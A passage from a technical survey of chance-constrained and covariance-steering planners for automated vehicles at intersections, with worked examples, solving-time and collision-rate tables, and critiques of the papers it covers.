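For a one-step plan, the risk constraint is 0.6% × z(both go) ≤ Δ. Under a 1% bound, both cars go, and under a 0.1% bound, B goes and A waits.

Adding a second step shows what the flow constraints do. Suppose the bound is 0.1% and B goes first, with a 90% chance of setting off on time and a 10% chance of being late. If A then turns, the risk is 0.05% when B was on time and 3% when B was late. The flow constraints assign a probability of 0.9 to the state where B was on time and 0.1 to the state where it was late.

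If A turns in both cases, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.345%, which exceeds the bound. If A turns only when B was on time, the risk is 0.045%. The expected progress is then 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4, so looking one step further ahead recovers most of the progress A lost by waiting.

Requiring z to be a whole number also reduces average progress. In the one-step problem with a 0.1% bound, a planner that could choose at random would let both cars go one time in six, with an average risk of exactly 0.1% and average progress of 11 instead of 10. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports a larger gain in a navigation test with a hazardous zone, where a planner that mixed policies had an average cost of 25.5, compared with 29.4 for the best single policy within the bound. But its individual runs could exceed the bound even when the average met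 it. At the intersection, one plan in six would carry a 0.6% risk, six times the bound, whereas the whole-number requirement makes every plan meet the bound.

### One bound for everyone

Now add car C, which crosses A's path at a different conflict point. C's crossing is worth 8 points, and if A and C both go, they have a 0.5% risk of colliding. B and C never meet. Under a 1% bound, A could go with B alone or with C alone, but if all three go, the total risk is 1.1%. One of them has to wait:

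| Who waits | Progress | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 0.5% |
| C | 16 | 0.6% |

The program makes A wait. A separate 1% bound for each pair would have let all three go.

Plans that branch are harder to combine across conflict points. In the two-step example, A turned only if B was on time. The state at the point where A meets C doesn't record whether B was late, so A's action there can't depend on it. Khonji and colleagues require A's actions to agree across points, but their formulas don't show how to match the states. A designer could add B to the state at the second point, but that would make the program larger. If every vehicle does what the manager expects, the plan has no branches and the problem doesn't arise.

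### The car that never gets to turn

In these examples, A waits because its turn is worth less than the other cars' crossings. If the other cars keep coming, A can wait forever. Khonji and colleagues prevent this by giving each vehicle that goes a score with four parts:

**U = λ₀ × speed + λ₁ × priority + λ₂ × √(waiting time) + λ₃ × average priority in the lane**

The designer chooses the weights λ. Priority is meant for emergency vehicles and runs, for example, from 1 to 10. The last part also helps the cars in front of an ambulance, because they would otherwise block it.

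They tested the waiting-time term with one car that wanted to turn left across endless traffic from the north and south. With λ₂ = 0, the car never entered the intersection. With λ₂ = 4, it entered after the tenth planning round. They explain that 4√10 is greater than 15, the number of other vehicles waiting, but 4√10 is about 12.6. Based on waiting time alone, the car would have needed 15 rounds, so either other parts of the score must have contributed or one of the printed numbers is wrong.

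The square root also makes the wait grow quickly with traffic. If each of the other cars is worth one point, displacing 15 of them takes 15 rounds of waiting, but displacing 30 takes 57. Khonji and colleagues aim to minimise the longest wait, but the square root does not. Four cars that have each waited 9 seconds together score as much as one car that has waited 144 seconds. A term that grew in proportion to waiting time, or faster, would give more priority to the car that has waited longest. A fixed limit on waiting would be easier to explain to its passengers, though the planner could not always meet it within Δ.

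With a chance constraint, this term gives a car more priority after a long wait without raising the total risk allowed. If the planner used a fixed penalty for collisions instead, the term would make it accept more risk the longer A waited.

*Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (Ghori, Adil and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness by the order of crossing. Its integer program coordinates two single-lane streams that cross at a right angle, and it uses fixed minimum distances instead of collision probabilities. The program penalizes each reversal, meaning a pair of vehicles that cross in the opposite order to their arrival. Reversals increase throughput by letting vehicles from one road cross as a tight group, which a strict order of arrival would break up.

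The penalty applies from the first reversal, so it protects even a car that has not waited long, but it does not grow with time. In the left-turn test, the penalty and the benefit weighed against it would be the same in every plan, so the car could still wait forever if the penalty were too small. If the penalty were large enough, vehicles would cross in order of arrival, much as they do under first-come-first-served.

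### From histories to states

This program grew out of planners for a single automated car. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning* (2019) describes one that learned typical paths for each manoeuvre from recorded driving and used them to predict what other drivers would do. The planner treated other drivers' intentions as hidden, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP planner assigns probabilities to whatever is hidden and updates them after each observation.

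The drawback of such a planner is that it is slow. In the worst case, it has to consider every possible history of actions and observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In the master's thesis *Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Alyassi (2020) set out to make these planners fast enough to use while driving. The thesis includes functions that estimate risk in under 50 microseconds and an early version of the managed intersection.

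Alyassi, Khonji and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency-Aware Intersection System for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles with Bounded Risk*, then applied a POMDP to the intersection. They estimated risk with a proven upper bound and with a faster method that stayed above the true risk in experiments but was not proven to do so. They simulated an intersection with only automated vehicles and another where human drivers followed traffic lights.

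Alyassi and Khonji first published their work on single cars in 2021. Later in that work, they replaced hidden intentions with transition probabilities. They treated a possible lane change by another driver, for example, as one of the next states. Histories that lead to the same situation then merge into one state. For a six-step plan on a simulated highway with six human-driven vehicles, this reduced the number of nodes from 32 million to 20,576. Khonji and colleagues added the conflict points and the shared bound a year later.

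The simpler model assumes that the planner can observe which manoeuvre each vehicle is carrying out. This is reasonable for connected vehicles that declare their routes, but less so for human drivers, whose approach often doesn't reveal whether they will turn.

### How long planning takes

Khonji and colleagues measured solving times for 16 automated vehicles spread evenly over an intersection of two-lane roads, with Δ = 5%:

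| Steps planned ahead | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 s | 0.042 s |
| 2 | 0.061 s | 1.09 s |
| 3 | 0.23 s | not given |
| 4 | 0.66 s | not given |
| 5 | 2.2 s | not given |
| 6 | 6.7 s | not given |

With two actions, each extra step multiplies the solving time by roughly three or four, but with three actions, the second step multiplies it by 26.

They consider a planning time of up to one second acceptable, since each step lasts one second. With two actions, they can plan four steps within that limit. They also call two steps usable with three actions, but this takes 1.09 seconds, which is over their limit, and preparing the problem adds another 0.07 seconds. A slightly faster computer would fix this case but would not help much with longer horizons, where the time grows too quickly.

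The table gives one time per setting, but whether a manager can always meet its deadline depends on the slowest case. Missing the deadline need not be dangerous, because integer-programming software can usually stop early and return the best plan found so far, which still satisfies the risk constraint. The manager also needs a fallback for when no plan satisfies the constraint. If two cars already crossing turn out to have a risk above Δ, the constraint is violated even if every other car waits.

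Khonji and colleagues simulated throughput for bounds from 0.01% to 15%, but they give planning times only for Δ = 5%. That bound is far looser than would be acceptable on a road, so a designer most needs planning times for tighter bounds, which they do not report.

In principle, tightening Δ could make the problem slower or faster to solve. If the bound is very loose, it hardly matters, and the software can let nearly every vehicle go. If it is very strict, the software can rule out any joint action whose risk alone exceeds Δ, which leaves a smaller problem. In between, many risky pairs would fit within the bound individually but not together, so the software has to search for the best combination, and ten such pairs give 1,024 combinations.

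The best evidence comes from Alyassi and Khonji, who timed their single-vehicle program at risk bounds of 5% and 10%. It took longer at the stricter bound in seven of eight cases. The largest relative difference was for a seven-step highway plan, which took 20.6 seconds at 5% and 10.6 seconds at 10%. The exception was a 25-step plan for a robot on a grid, which took 9.0 seconds at 5% and 11.3 seconds at 10%. Both bounds are far looser than one in a million, and the trend could reverse if very strict bounds remove most of the risky choices.

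Very small bounds also cause a numerical problem. Gurobi, the solver Alyassi and Khonji used, by default accepts constraint violations of up to about one in a million. If Δ is also one in a million, a plan with twice the permitted risk can pass. The designer can avoid this by removing any joint action whose risk is far above Δ and then multiplying both sides of the risk constraint by a million.

### Faster approximations

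Larger intersections will probably need an approximate method. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) puts the limit for exact integer programs at a few dozen agents when they all share one budget. *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations* (2025) notes that heuristic methods for intersection scheduling are fast but may miss the best schedule, while exact methods can take longer.

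Alyassi and Khonji use randomised rounding, which works as follows:

1. Solve the program with z allowed to be any fraction between 0 and 1, which is much faster.
2. In each state, choose one action at random, with probabilities in proportion to the values of z.
3. Check the risk constraint, and draw again if the plan violates it.

In the one-step example with a 0.1% bound, the first stage gives "both go" a weight of one sixth and "B goes, A waits" a weight of five sixths. The random draw usually picks the second plan, which passes the check. If it picks the first, which fails, the planner draws again.

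For the seven-step highway plan at 5%, rounding took 3.9 seconds instead of 20.6 and gave a plan whose objective value was 4.7% worse. At 10%, it found the best plan. Alyassi and Khonji report that rounding always reached at least 94% of the optimum on the grid, but their results include a slightly worse case, a 35-step plan at 10% whose objective value was 8% worse than the best.

In the grid results, doubling the bound from 5% to 10% also reduced the cost of the exact 35-step plan by 5% but did not change the cost of the rounded plan. A manager that used rounding might therefore gain little from a looser bound, and its throughput would be a poor guide to how much a stricter bound really reduces throughput.

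Rounding also does not guarantee the quality of the resulting plan. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2022) provides such a guarantee for a single decision-maker. The exact problem is NP-hard even with two steps, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Khonji's method rounds progress to a limited set of values and stores the lowest risk of achieving each one. For the two-step example, the stored list would include 10 points at no risk, 15.4 at 0.045% and 16 at 0.345%. The planner then chooses the highest value whose risk is within Δ.

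The method rounds progress but not risk, so the plan always meets the bound. The designer can choose how close the plan must come to the best one, and closer plans take longer to compute. The guarantee requires that each state share possible futures with only a few others. Khonji and colleagues left a similar guarantee for many vehicles to future work.

Later work has mostly taken other directions. In the master's thesis *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), supervised by Khonji, Araia trained several vehicles by trial and error in simulation while limiting the probability of a risky state, but left intersections to future work.

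Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, keep the shared bound but divide it among the agents. Each agent looks for the shortest path within its share of the risk, and a separate search resolves conflicts between the paths. If an agent can't find a path, the planner can transfer unused risk from the others. Alternatively, it can set a common penalty for risk, which each agent weighs against path length. Dividing the bound avoids solving one large program, but the bound covers only hazards in the surroundings, such as passing close to an obstacle. The search forbids collisions between agents and doesn't assign them a probability. At an intersection, the main risk is a collision between two vehicles, so a manager would have to decide how to count that risk against the two vehicles' shares.

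Zhihao Lin and colleagues developed a planner for automated and human-driven vehicles at unsignalised intersections (University of Glasgow, 2025). It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and uses most of its time on the promising ones. The search can stop at any deadline, which suits a manager that replans every second, but if it stops early it may not have found the best plan.

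## Planning continuous trajectories for connected vehicles

A planner that picks from a fixed menu of manoeuvres can only make car A wait or go, perhaps at one of two speeds. Slowing by 10 km/h on the approach and passing just behind B might be better, but the planner can't choose this unless a designer has included it. Continuous planners choose the acceleration and steering at every time step. This makes better use of the road, but the planner has to solve a much harder optimisation problem several times a second.

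Bai and colleagues published two such planners in August 2025. In *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing*, an intersection manager plans for all vehicles at once. In *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs*, the vehicles negotiate a plan among themselves by radio. Both planners use covariance steering, which controls the uncertainty around each path as well as the path itself.

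### Steering the spread as well as the path

With covariance steering, the planner decides in advance how strongly each vehicle will correct its errors along the way. In the negotiating planner, the acceleration and steering at step k are

**uₖ = mₖ + Kₖ × (x̂ₖ − x̄ₖ)**

Here mₖ is the planned control, x̄ₖ is the planned state (position, heading and speed), and x̂ₖ is the vehicle's estimate of its state when it gets there. The feedback gain Kₖ sets the size of the correction. Changing m moves the average path, and changing K widens or narrows the spread around it. The manager's planner corrects for the difference between each measurement and its predicted value, which serves the same purpose.

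Suppose a car's position along the road starts with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and disturbances add a random error of 0.1 m every tenth of a second. Without corrections, the standard deviation reaches 0.54 m after 20 steps. If the car removes 20% of its error at each step, it falls to 0.17 m. For two such cars, the half-plane bound gives these safety margins:

| Risk bound (one pair, one time step) | No corrections | 20% correction per step |
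|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 m | 0.30 m |
| 1% | 1.77 m | 0.55 m |
| One in a million | 3.62 m | 1.12 m |

Corrections save 0.7 m at a 10% risk bound and 2.5 m at a one-in-a-million bound, so covariance steering should help most at the strict bounds needed on real roads.

The example assumes that the car can measure its error exactly. In practice, the car estimates its state with a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements. The filter's error doesn't depend on the controls, so feedback can't reduce the spread below that error.

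Corrections also use up acceleration and steering that the vehicle may need for other purposes. The manager's planner therefore has a second chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding the vehicle's control limits to 5%. A car already braking almost as hard as it can has little capacity left for corrections, so the planner has to allow a wider spread.

Okamoto, Goldshtein and Tsiotras (2018), in *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints*, showed that without chance constraints, a designer can plan the average path and the spread around it separately. A chance constraint links the two, because a wider spread requires the average path to stay farther from the constraint boundary. They also showed how to turn the combined problem into a convex one.

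The planner can also set a target for the spread at the end of the plan. *PRISM* (2026) and the negotiating planner both treat this target as an upper limit, which gives the optimiser more freedom than requiring an exact match. In the negotiating planner's simulations, the standard deviation of each position coordinate starts at 0.63 m and must end at 0.39 m or less.

### Making the chance constraint convex

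In a convex problem, the average of two permissible plans is also permissible, and software can find the best plan quickly and reliably. Collision avoidance is not convex, because vehicle A can pass safely in front of vehicle B or behind it, but the average of those two plans may cause a crash.

In the manager's planner, Bai and colleagues make the constraint convex in three steps:

1. Replace the vehicle's equations of motion with linear ones that are accurate near the previous plan.
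2. Replace the circle of possible collisions with a half-plane, whose direction also comes from the previous plan. The separation in that direction is then a linear function of the planned controls.
3. Write the standard deviation of the separation as the length of a vector whose entries are linear in the feedback gains.

The half-plane condition then becomes

**(separation, linear in m) − d ≥ z(1 − ξ) × ‖vector, linear in the gains‖**

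where d is the collision distance and ξ is the risk bound. The length of a vector is a convex function and z is positive for any ξ below 0.5, so this is a second-order cone constraint, a type that standard solvers can handle. The solver can satisfy it by moving the cars apart or by making either car correct its errors more strongly. (The printed version lacks a pair of brackets around the second car's terms, so two of them have the wrong sign.)

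The drawback is that the half-plane largely fixes the crossing order. If A passes behind B in the previous plan, the new constraint keeps A on that side, even if going first would now be better. Bai and colleagues allow any trajectory as the starting plan, but the choice of trajectory can decide which vehicle goes first.

Other planners choose the crossing order separately. Hult, Zanon and colleagues, in *Optimisation-based coordination of connected, automated vehicles at intersections*, find it with a mixed-integer program and then calculate the controls with a nonlinear program. Akbari and Thunberg, in *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations*, keep vehicles on fixed paths and break the problem into a series of two-dimensional graph searches. A predictive controller then smooths the resulting trajectories.

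*A Spatial-Domain Coordinated Control Method for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) plans over distance instead of time, which avoids the half-plane. The unknowns then include each vehicle's arrival time at each point on its path, so for a given order, "A leaves the conflict point before B arrives" is a linear constraint.

Bai and colleagues use the same bound for every pair and time step. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) instead optimize how risk is allocated, which gave less cautious plans in a spacecraft docking problem. At an intersection, the repeated calculations this requires would have to finish within a fraction of a second.

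### Twenty cars and one manager

Bai and colleagues simulated a 20 m by 20 m conflict area inside a 100 m by 100 m control zone. The manager replans every 0.1 seconds and plans 2 seconds ahead, with a collision-risk bound of 0.1 per pair of vehicles and time step. They compared their method with three others. Standard stochastic predictive control plans the average path but uses a fixed feedback gain. Space-time search reserves blocks of road and time for each vehicle in turn. The third method adds replanning to that search, with a buffer that grows as errors accumulate.

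The table shows the share of runs with a collision, out of 500, and the average total passing time over 200 runs:

| Vehicles | Covariance steering | Standard stochastic control | Space-time search | Search with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4%, 7.1 s | 1.0%, 7.3 s | 0.6%, 8.5 s | 0.4%, 9.4 s |
| 10 | 1.6%, 10.4 s | 3.0%, 11.1 s | 2.4%, 13.2 s | 2.0%, 15.3 s |
| 15 | 3.0%, 14.3 s | 5.6%, 15.7 s | 4.6%, 19.7 s | 4.0%, 23.8 s |
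| 20 | 5.0%, 18.9 s | 11.0%, 21.1 s | 9.0%, 27.1 s | 7.0%, 32.2 s |

With 20 vehicles, covariance steering handles 63 vehicles a minute, compared with 57 for standard stochastic control and 44 for space-time search. The comparison with standard stochastic control is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in whether the planner can choose the feedback gains. Collisions occurred in 25 runs with covariance steering and 55 without it, a difference too large to be chance. The search with replanning had collisions in 35 runs. Its difference from covariance steering could be chance, but it also took 70% longer to clear the intersection.

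The two search methods are slow because they plan vehicles one at a time. The first vehicle can choose from the whole road, and each later one has to fit around earlier reservations.

None of these collision rates would be acceptable on a road. If each failed run had one collision, a 5% failure rate in runs with 20 vehicles means one collision per 400 vehicles, which is 2,500 times the human rate of one per million. The bound of 0.1 doesn't rule this out because it applies separately to each pair of vehicles at each time step, and a run with 20 vehicles has 190 pairs and about 190 time steps. The actual rate is far below the sum of these limits because most pairs are never close and replanning ten times a second corrects many errors before they cause a collision.

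The planner's minimum distance between cars may have added collisions. It keeps the centres of two cars at least 4 m apart, plus the safety margin, but cars 4 m long and 2 m wide can touch corner to corner with their centres up to 4.5 m apart.

The traffic was also unrealistically heavy. Vehicles arrived at 1.2 per lane per second, roughly twice what a busy motorway lane carries. The passing times therefore show how quickly the manager clears a sudden burst, but not how much traffic it can handle over an hour.

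### Sharing the work among vehicles

Bai and colleagues estimate that the manager's computation grows with the cube of the number of vehicles, but they don't report its planning times. They do report that a centralised version of the negotiating planner took 6.6 seconds to plan for 20 vehicles, which is far too slow when the vehicles should replace the plan after a tenth of a second.

The negotiating planner splits the problem using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which solves the parts in turn and penalises any mismatch between their solutions. One part holds the spread fixed, which also fixes the required distance between two cars, and looks for average paths that keep that distance. The other part holds the paths fixed and looks for gains that keep the spread within the limit set by the available distance.

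The vehicles then share the work on each part:

1. Every vehicle receives its neighbours' latest plans.
2. It calculates its own best plan on the assumption that the neighbours keep theirs.
3. It moves halfway from its old plan to the new one and broadcasts the result.
4. The vehicles repeat this for up to four rounds for the paths and two for the spread.

Moving only halfway to the new plan matters when vehicles A and B would both take the same gap. Each vehicle's new plan is compatible with the other's old plan. If the constraints are convex, the average of these two pairs of plans also satisfies them, and the halfway step produces exactly that average.

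A small neural network reduces the work further by selecting up to five vehicles that each car needs to consider. Bai and colleagues give these average computing times:

| Vehicles | Centralised | Negotiated, all neighbours | Negotiated, selected neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 231 ms | 51 ms | 47 ms |
| 8 | 872 ms | 72 ms | 64 ms |
| 12 | 1,649 ms | 84 ms | 73 ms |
| 16 | 3,768 ms | 93 ms | 80 ms |
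| 20 | 6,574 ms | 101 ms | 86 ms |

For 20 vehicles, negotiation with selected neighbours is 77 times faster than centralised planning, with similar collision rates and passing times. Almost all of the speedup comes from parallel computation, but negotiating with only selected neighbours, rather than all of them, reduces the average computation time from just above the 100 ms replanning interval to below it.

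Bai and colleagues argue that vehicles can stop negotiating after any round and still have a permissible plan. This holds only if they start from a permissible plan and each vehicle treats the collision constraint as binding. The paper includes that constraint both as a penalty and as a binding constraint, and a builder shouldn't rely on the penalty alone. With the initial position uncertainty in their simulations, the stopping tolerance would accept a plan in which, at one time step, two cars are separated by only the basic safety distance, with no added margin for uncertainty.

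Related methods don't offer the same guarantee. *Operator Splitting Covariance Steering for Safe Stochastic Nonlinear Control* (2024) also uses ADMM to separate the path, the spread and the chance constraints, but notes that intermediate solutions can temporarily violate the constraints. *Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees for Self-Reconfiguring Robotic Boats* (2026) runs only one ADMM iteration per control step, which leaves the plan far from converged, and then passes the planned velocities through a separate safety filter. An intersection planner that has to stop iterating early would benefit from a similar check.

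### Fewer collisions in less time

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of modelling uncertainty by comparing the full negotiating planner with one that plans only the average paths. With 20 vehicles, the full version reduced the collision rate from 8.0% to 4.5% and the total passing time from 16.85 to 14.43 seconds. Throughput rose from 71 to 83 vehicles a minute, but computing time rose from 35 to 86 ms.

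A planner that accounts for uncertainty can be both safer and faster than one that ignores it, even though a stricter risk bound normally increases travel time. This is possible because a planner that ignores uncertainty leaves too much distance in some places and too little in others.

Suppose a car passes ten others, and the standard deviation of the distance between them is 0.2 m in nine passes and 0.8 m in the tenth. A fixed buffer of 0.65 m per pass adds up to 6.5 m and leaves a 21% total risk of collision, nearly all of it from the tenth pass. If the planner instead limits the risk to 1% per pass, it keeps a margin of 0.47 m in each of the nine passes and 1.86 m in the tenth. These margins add up to about 6 m, and the total risk is at most 10%. Covariance steering can shorten the margins further by reducing the standard deviations. Even then, tightening the risk bound adds delay.

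Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation, that precise modelling lets vehicles take more aggressive trajectories where it is safe to do so. But the full version also adjusts its basic safety distance, between 1.1 and 1.5 times the distance that counts as a collision, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this adjustment from that of covariance steering. If they ran each version 200 times, as in their main tests, the collision rates correspond to 16 and 9 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

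The negotiating planner also had fewer collisions than two other planners. In 100 simulations of four cars turning left at once, it had 3 collisions at an average speed of 9.4 m/s, compared with 8 at 8.3 m/s for an improved space-time search and 12 at 8.8 m/s for a distributed planner that models tracking errors but not the spread. With 30 vehicles, its collision rate was 30% lower than that of the space-time search and 41% lower than that of the distributed planner.

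### Tests with small robots

The real-world experiments in *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs* used four wheeled robots, each 45 cm long, with a top speed of 0.6 m/s. The robots crossed a laboratory intersection 8.4 m square and exchanged plans over Wi-Fi. In one experiment, all four turned left. In the other, three robots also had to avoid a moving obstacle that didn't communicate.

| | Four left turns | Unexpected obstacle |
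|---|---|---|
| Successful runs (of 50) | 49 | 48 |
| Smallest separation | 10.2 cm | 8.8 cm |
| Average computing time | 73 ms | 77 ms |
| Longest computing time | 95 ms | 105 ms |

The robot experiments show that the method works with real sensors, motors and radio links. They provide little evidence about collision rates, because with only 50 runs of each experiment the true failure rate could be 10% or more. The paper doesn't explain what caused the three failures. A collision would have reduced the smallest separation to zero, so either the failures weren't collisions or the separation figures exclude them.

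When planning took longer than 100 ms, the robots continued with their previous plan. This happened rarely with four robots but could become common with more vehicles. Planning took 73 ms on average for the four robots, compared with 47 ms for four vehicles in simulation. If planning for 20 vehicles slowed by the same factor between simulation and robots, it would take about 130 ms.

### Replanning only when needed

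*Autonomous Intersection Crossing With Vehicle Location Uncertainty* (Vitale, Kolios and Ellinas, 2022) takes a simpler approach. It keeps every vehicle on a straight path and uses an integer program to choose only the acceleration profiles, either for one vehicle at a time or for all of them together. Unlike covariance steering, this can't shrink the vehicles' uncertainty ellipses.

A new position report can shrink the uncertainty ellipses. In *Periodic and Event-Triggering for Joint Capacity Maximization and Safe Intersection Crossing*, vehicles report their positions regularly, and the manager uses the smaller ellipses to replan. Without these reports, it would have to reserve space for all the uncertainty that might accumulate before a vehicle reaches the conflict area.

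Replanning at every opportunity took 112 optimisations per vehicle. An event-triggered version, which replans only when set conditions are met, took 8.8, or 92.2% fewer. Vitale and colleagues simulated 10,000 vehicles with ε = 10⁻⁵, where ε is the probability that a vehicle is outside its ellipse at a given step. This is one of the strictest settings in intersection research. Over a 20-step crossing, it limits the collision probability for a pair of vehicles to 0.04%, and the real probability should be much lower because the ellipses are very conservative.

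The capacity result measures the distance vehicles travel rather than the number that clear the intersection. Replanning increased this distance by 11% to 12% in the tail of the distribution. Vehicles that travel further in the same time spend less time at the intersection, which makes room for others, but throughput may not rise by the same percentage. The simulated traffic also had no turning vehicles, which cause many of the conflicts at a real intersection.

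*Optimizing Vehicle Re-Ordering Events in Coordinated Autonomous Intersection Crossings* (Vitale, Kolios and Ellinas, 2022) presents a later version that also lets the manager change the crossing order. The paper reports that this version admits more vehicles and raises their average speed compared with earlier methods. Event triggering reduced the number of optimisations by less than in the earlier version, by 47.6% in average traffic and 34.2% in heavy traffic.

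### When radio channels are scarce

All of these planners depend on recent information about each vehicle, and radio capacity limits how much of it arrives. Bai and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles sharing fewer than 20 channels, so only some could send an update at each step. The manager had to rely on less certain predictions for the rest.

| Channels for 20 vehicles | Runs with a collision | Total passing time |
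|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | 18.9 s |
| 15 | 5.6% | 19.3 s |
| 10 | 7.0% | 19.9 s |
| 5 | 9.4% | 20.9 s |

Cutting the channels from 20 to 5 nearly doubled the collision rate, although the bound stayed at 0.1. Wider margins compensated for only part of the extra uncertainty, and they made passing times longer. The collision rate rose more for the search with replanning, from 7.0% to 13.8%.

These results depend on a scheduler that decides which vehicles may transmit. It favours vehicles with uncertain positions, those inside the conflict area, and those that have sent few updates recently. With 10 channels, it led to about 25% fewer collisions than a scheduler that favours the vehicles with the oldest information. A scheduler that gave every vehicle a turn in a fixed order did worse than both.

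The scheduler needs some work before anyone could use it on a road. Its priority formula includes each vehicle's latest estimate of its own state, which the manager doesn't have until the update arrives. Vehicles would have to calculate their own priorities and send them, which would use some of the radio capacity the scheduler is meant to save. The formula also compares squared coordinates instead of distances from the planned path, so moving the map's origin changes the priorities.

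Lost messages had little effect. With 10 channels, the collision rate was 7.0% when 5% of messages failed and 7.2% when the failure rate varied with distance from the manager. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Surprisingly, the collision rate fell once measurement noise exceeded about 2.75 times its normal level. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the Kalman filter relying more on its predictions, but noisier measurements can't make a well-tuned filter more accurate. It's more likely that the planner widened its margins, or the drop may be due to chance.

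Negotiation requires more radio communication than central planning. In the simulations with a manager, the radio carries ten messages a second, one per planning cycle. The negotiating planner may need six rounds of broadcasts in each cycle, and Bai and colleagues don't report how it performs when messages are late or lost. It saves computing time partly by using more radio capacity, so its advantage could disappear at a busy intersection.

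Other work accounts for communication problems in the planning itself. *Intersection Crossing of Autonomous Vehicles for Communication Links with Packet Losses* (2022) applies a chance constraint to the crossing condition, so the plan allows for messages that might not arrive. *The Optimal Control Algorithm of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts* (2025) adds communication delay to the model of each vehicle's motion.

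### Planners from 2026

Two planners from 2026 handle similar numbers of vehicles but are designed to rule out collisions instead of limiting their probability. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) doesn't require vehicles to share their intentions. Each vehicle plans an efficient route and keeps a contingency plan inside a region that is safe whatever the others do. In one simulation, 50 vehicles turned or went straight without a collision.

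That result doesn't show that the method is safer than covariance steering. At one collision per 400 vehicles, the planner of Bai and colleagues would also get 50 vehicles through without a collision about 88% of the time. The proof is stronger evidence, but it holds only if its assumptions about how vehicles move and what they can sense are correct.

*Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection* (2026) arranges vehicles in a platoon with regular gaps, so that vehicles on one road pass through the gaps between those on the other. In the CARLA simulator, 21 vehicles repeatedly crossed their own figure-eight path without colliding. They started close to the desired arrangement, and the proof covers only a closed path with one intersection. The method does not yet handle vehicles that arrive at irregular times and leave in different directions, as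 they do at a public intersection.

Algorithms for cooperative intersections have been widely studied, but experimental demonstrations remain limited, according to *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026). In the paper's own demonstration, a central controller schedules one-tenth-scale cars so that they cross without stopping.

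## Planning for one automated vehicle among human drivers

Without an intersection manager, a single automated car has to infer from its sensor data where the human drivers around it are going. In the running example, car A is planning a left turn, and the driver of the oncoming car, B, might yield, also turn left, or drive straight. A's forecasting software assigns a probability to each manoeuvre.

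### Fitting several manoeuvres under one bound

The chance constraint applies to the average of the collision probabilities under B's manoeuvres, weighted by how likely each manoeuvre is. Suppose B is due in only 4 seconds if it drives on, and the rest of the running example is unchanged. The probability of a collision is then 10.6% if B drives on and practically zero if B yields. If there is a 5% chance that B drives on, the overall probability is 5% × 10.6%, or about 0.5%.

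The simplest way to keep this average within Δ is to apply the same limit to every manoeuvre, as Nair and colleagues did in 2021:

**Pₖ ≤ Δ for every manoeuvre k**

where Pₖ is the probability of a collision if B carries out manoeuvre k. Under a 1% bound, A has to wait, because 10.6% is too high, even though B will almost certainly yield. Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*, let the limits differ:

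**Pₖ ≤ δₖ for every manoeuvre k, and π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂ + … ≤ Δ**

Here πₖ is the probability of manoeuvre k. The planner chooses the limits δₖ together with the plan, which is a form of risk allocation. A may now turn. In both versions, Δ applies to one other vehicle at one time step.

Equal limits leave some of the allowed risk unused, but they don't depend on the forecast probabilities, because if every Pₖ is at most 1%, so is any weighted average of them. With separate limits, an error in the forecast probabilities can push the risk above the bound. If the software puts the chance that B drives on at 5% and the true figure is 20%, the real risk of A's turn is 2.1%, about twice the bound. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, warn that these probabilities are usually poor and that relying on them entirely could cause collisions.

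Neither version covers a manoeuvre that is missing from the list. In the 2021 tests, a neural network predicted B's path from 16 typical trajectories. The planner kept the three most likely and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, so the bound did not cover the other 13.

### Why a fixed plan may never go

A fixed plan uses the same controls whatever B does. Suppose B is equally likely to yield or drive on. A fixed plan to turn now has a 5.3% collision risk, which exceeds a 1% bound, so A waits. It replans a moment later and gets the same answer for as long as B's intention stays unclear. If B's driver is waiting for A to go first, neither car moves.

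A plan with branches avoids this deadlock, because A can creep forward and decide once B has shown what it will do. The shared first part has to be safe for every manoeuvre, but each branch has to be safe only for its own. Mustafa and colleagues' planner minimises

**cost of the shared part + Σ πₖ × cost of branch k**

so a likely manoeuvre has more influence on how A starts.

Feedback allows finer adjustments within each branch. Leaving out a similar term for A's own motion errors, the controls in the 2023 planner are

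**u = h + K × (o − μ)**

where h is the planned control, K is a feedback gain like the one in covariance steering, o is B's measured position, and μ is B's expected position under that manoeuvre. If B arrives earlier than expected, A can brake slightly without a new plan.

Feedback on B's position helps only if that position helps predict where B will be next. Many forecasts give a separate distribution for each time step and don't link them. Nair and colleagues link them by assuming that if B is one standard deviation ahead of the forecast now, it will be about one standard deviation ahead at the next step. Their planner also finds the step after which the likely positions under different manoeuvres no longer overlap, and they assume that A knows B's manoeuvre from then on. A driver who slows down and then changes their mind would violate that assumption.

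### What feedback is worth

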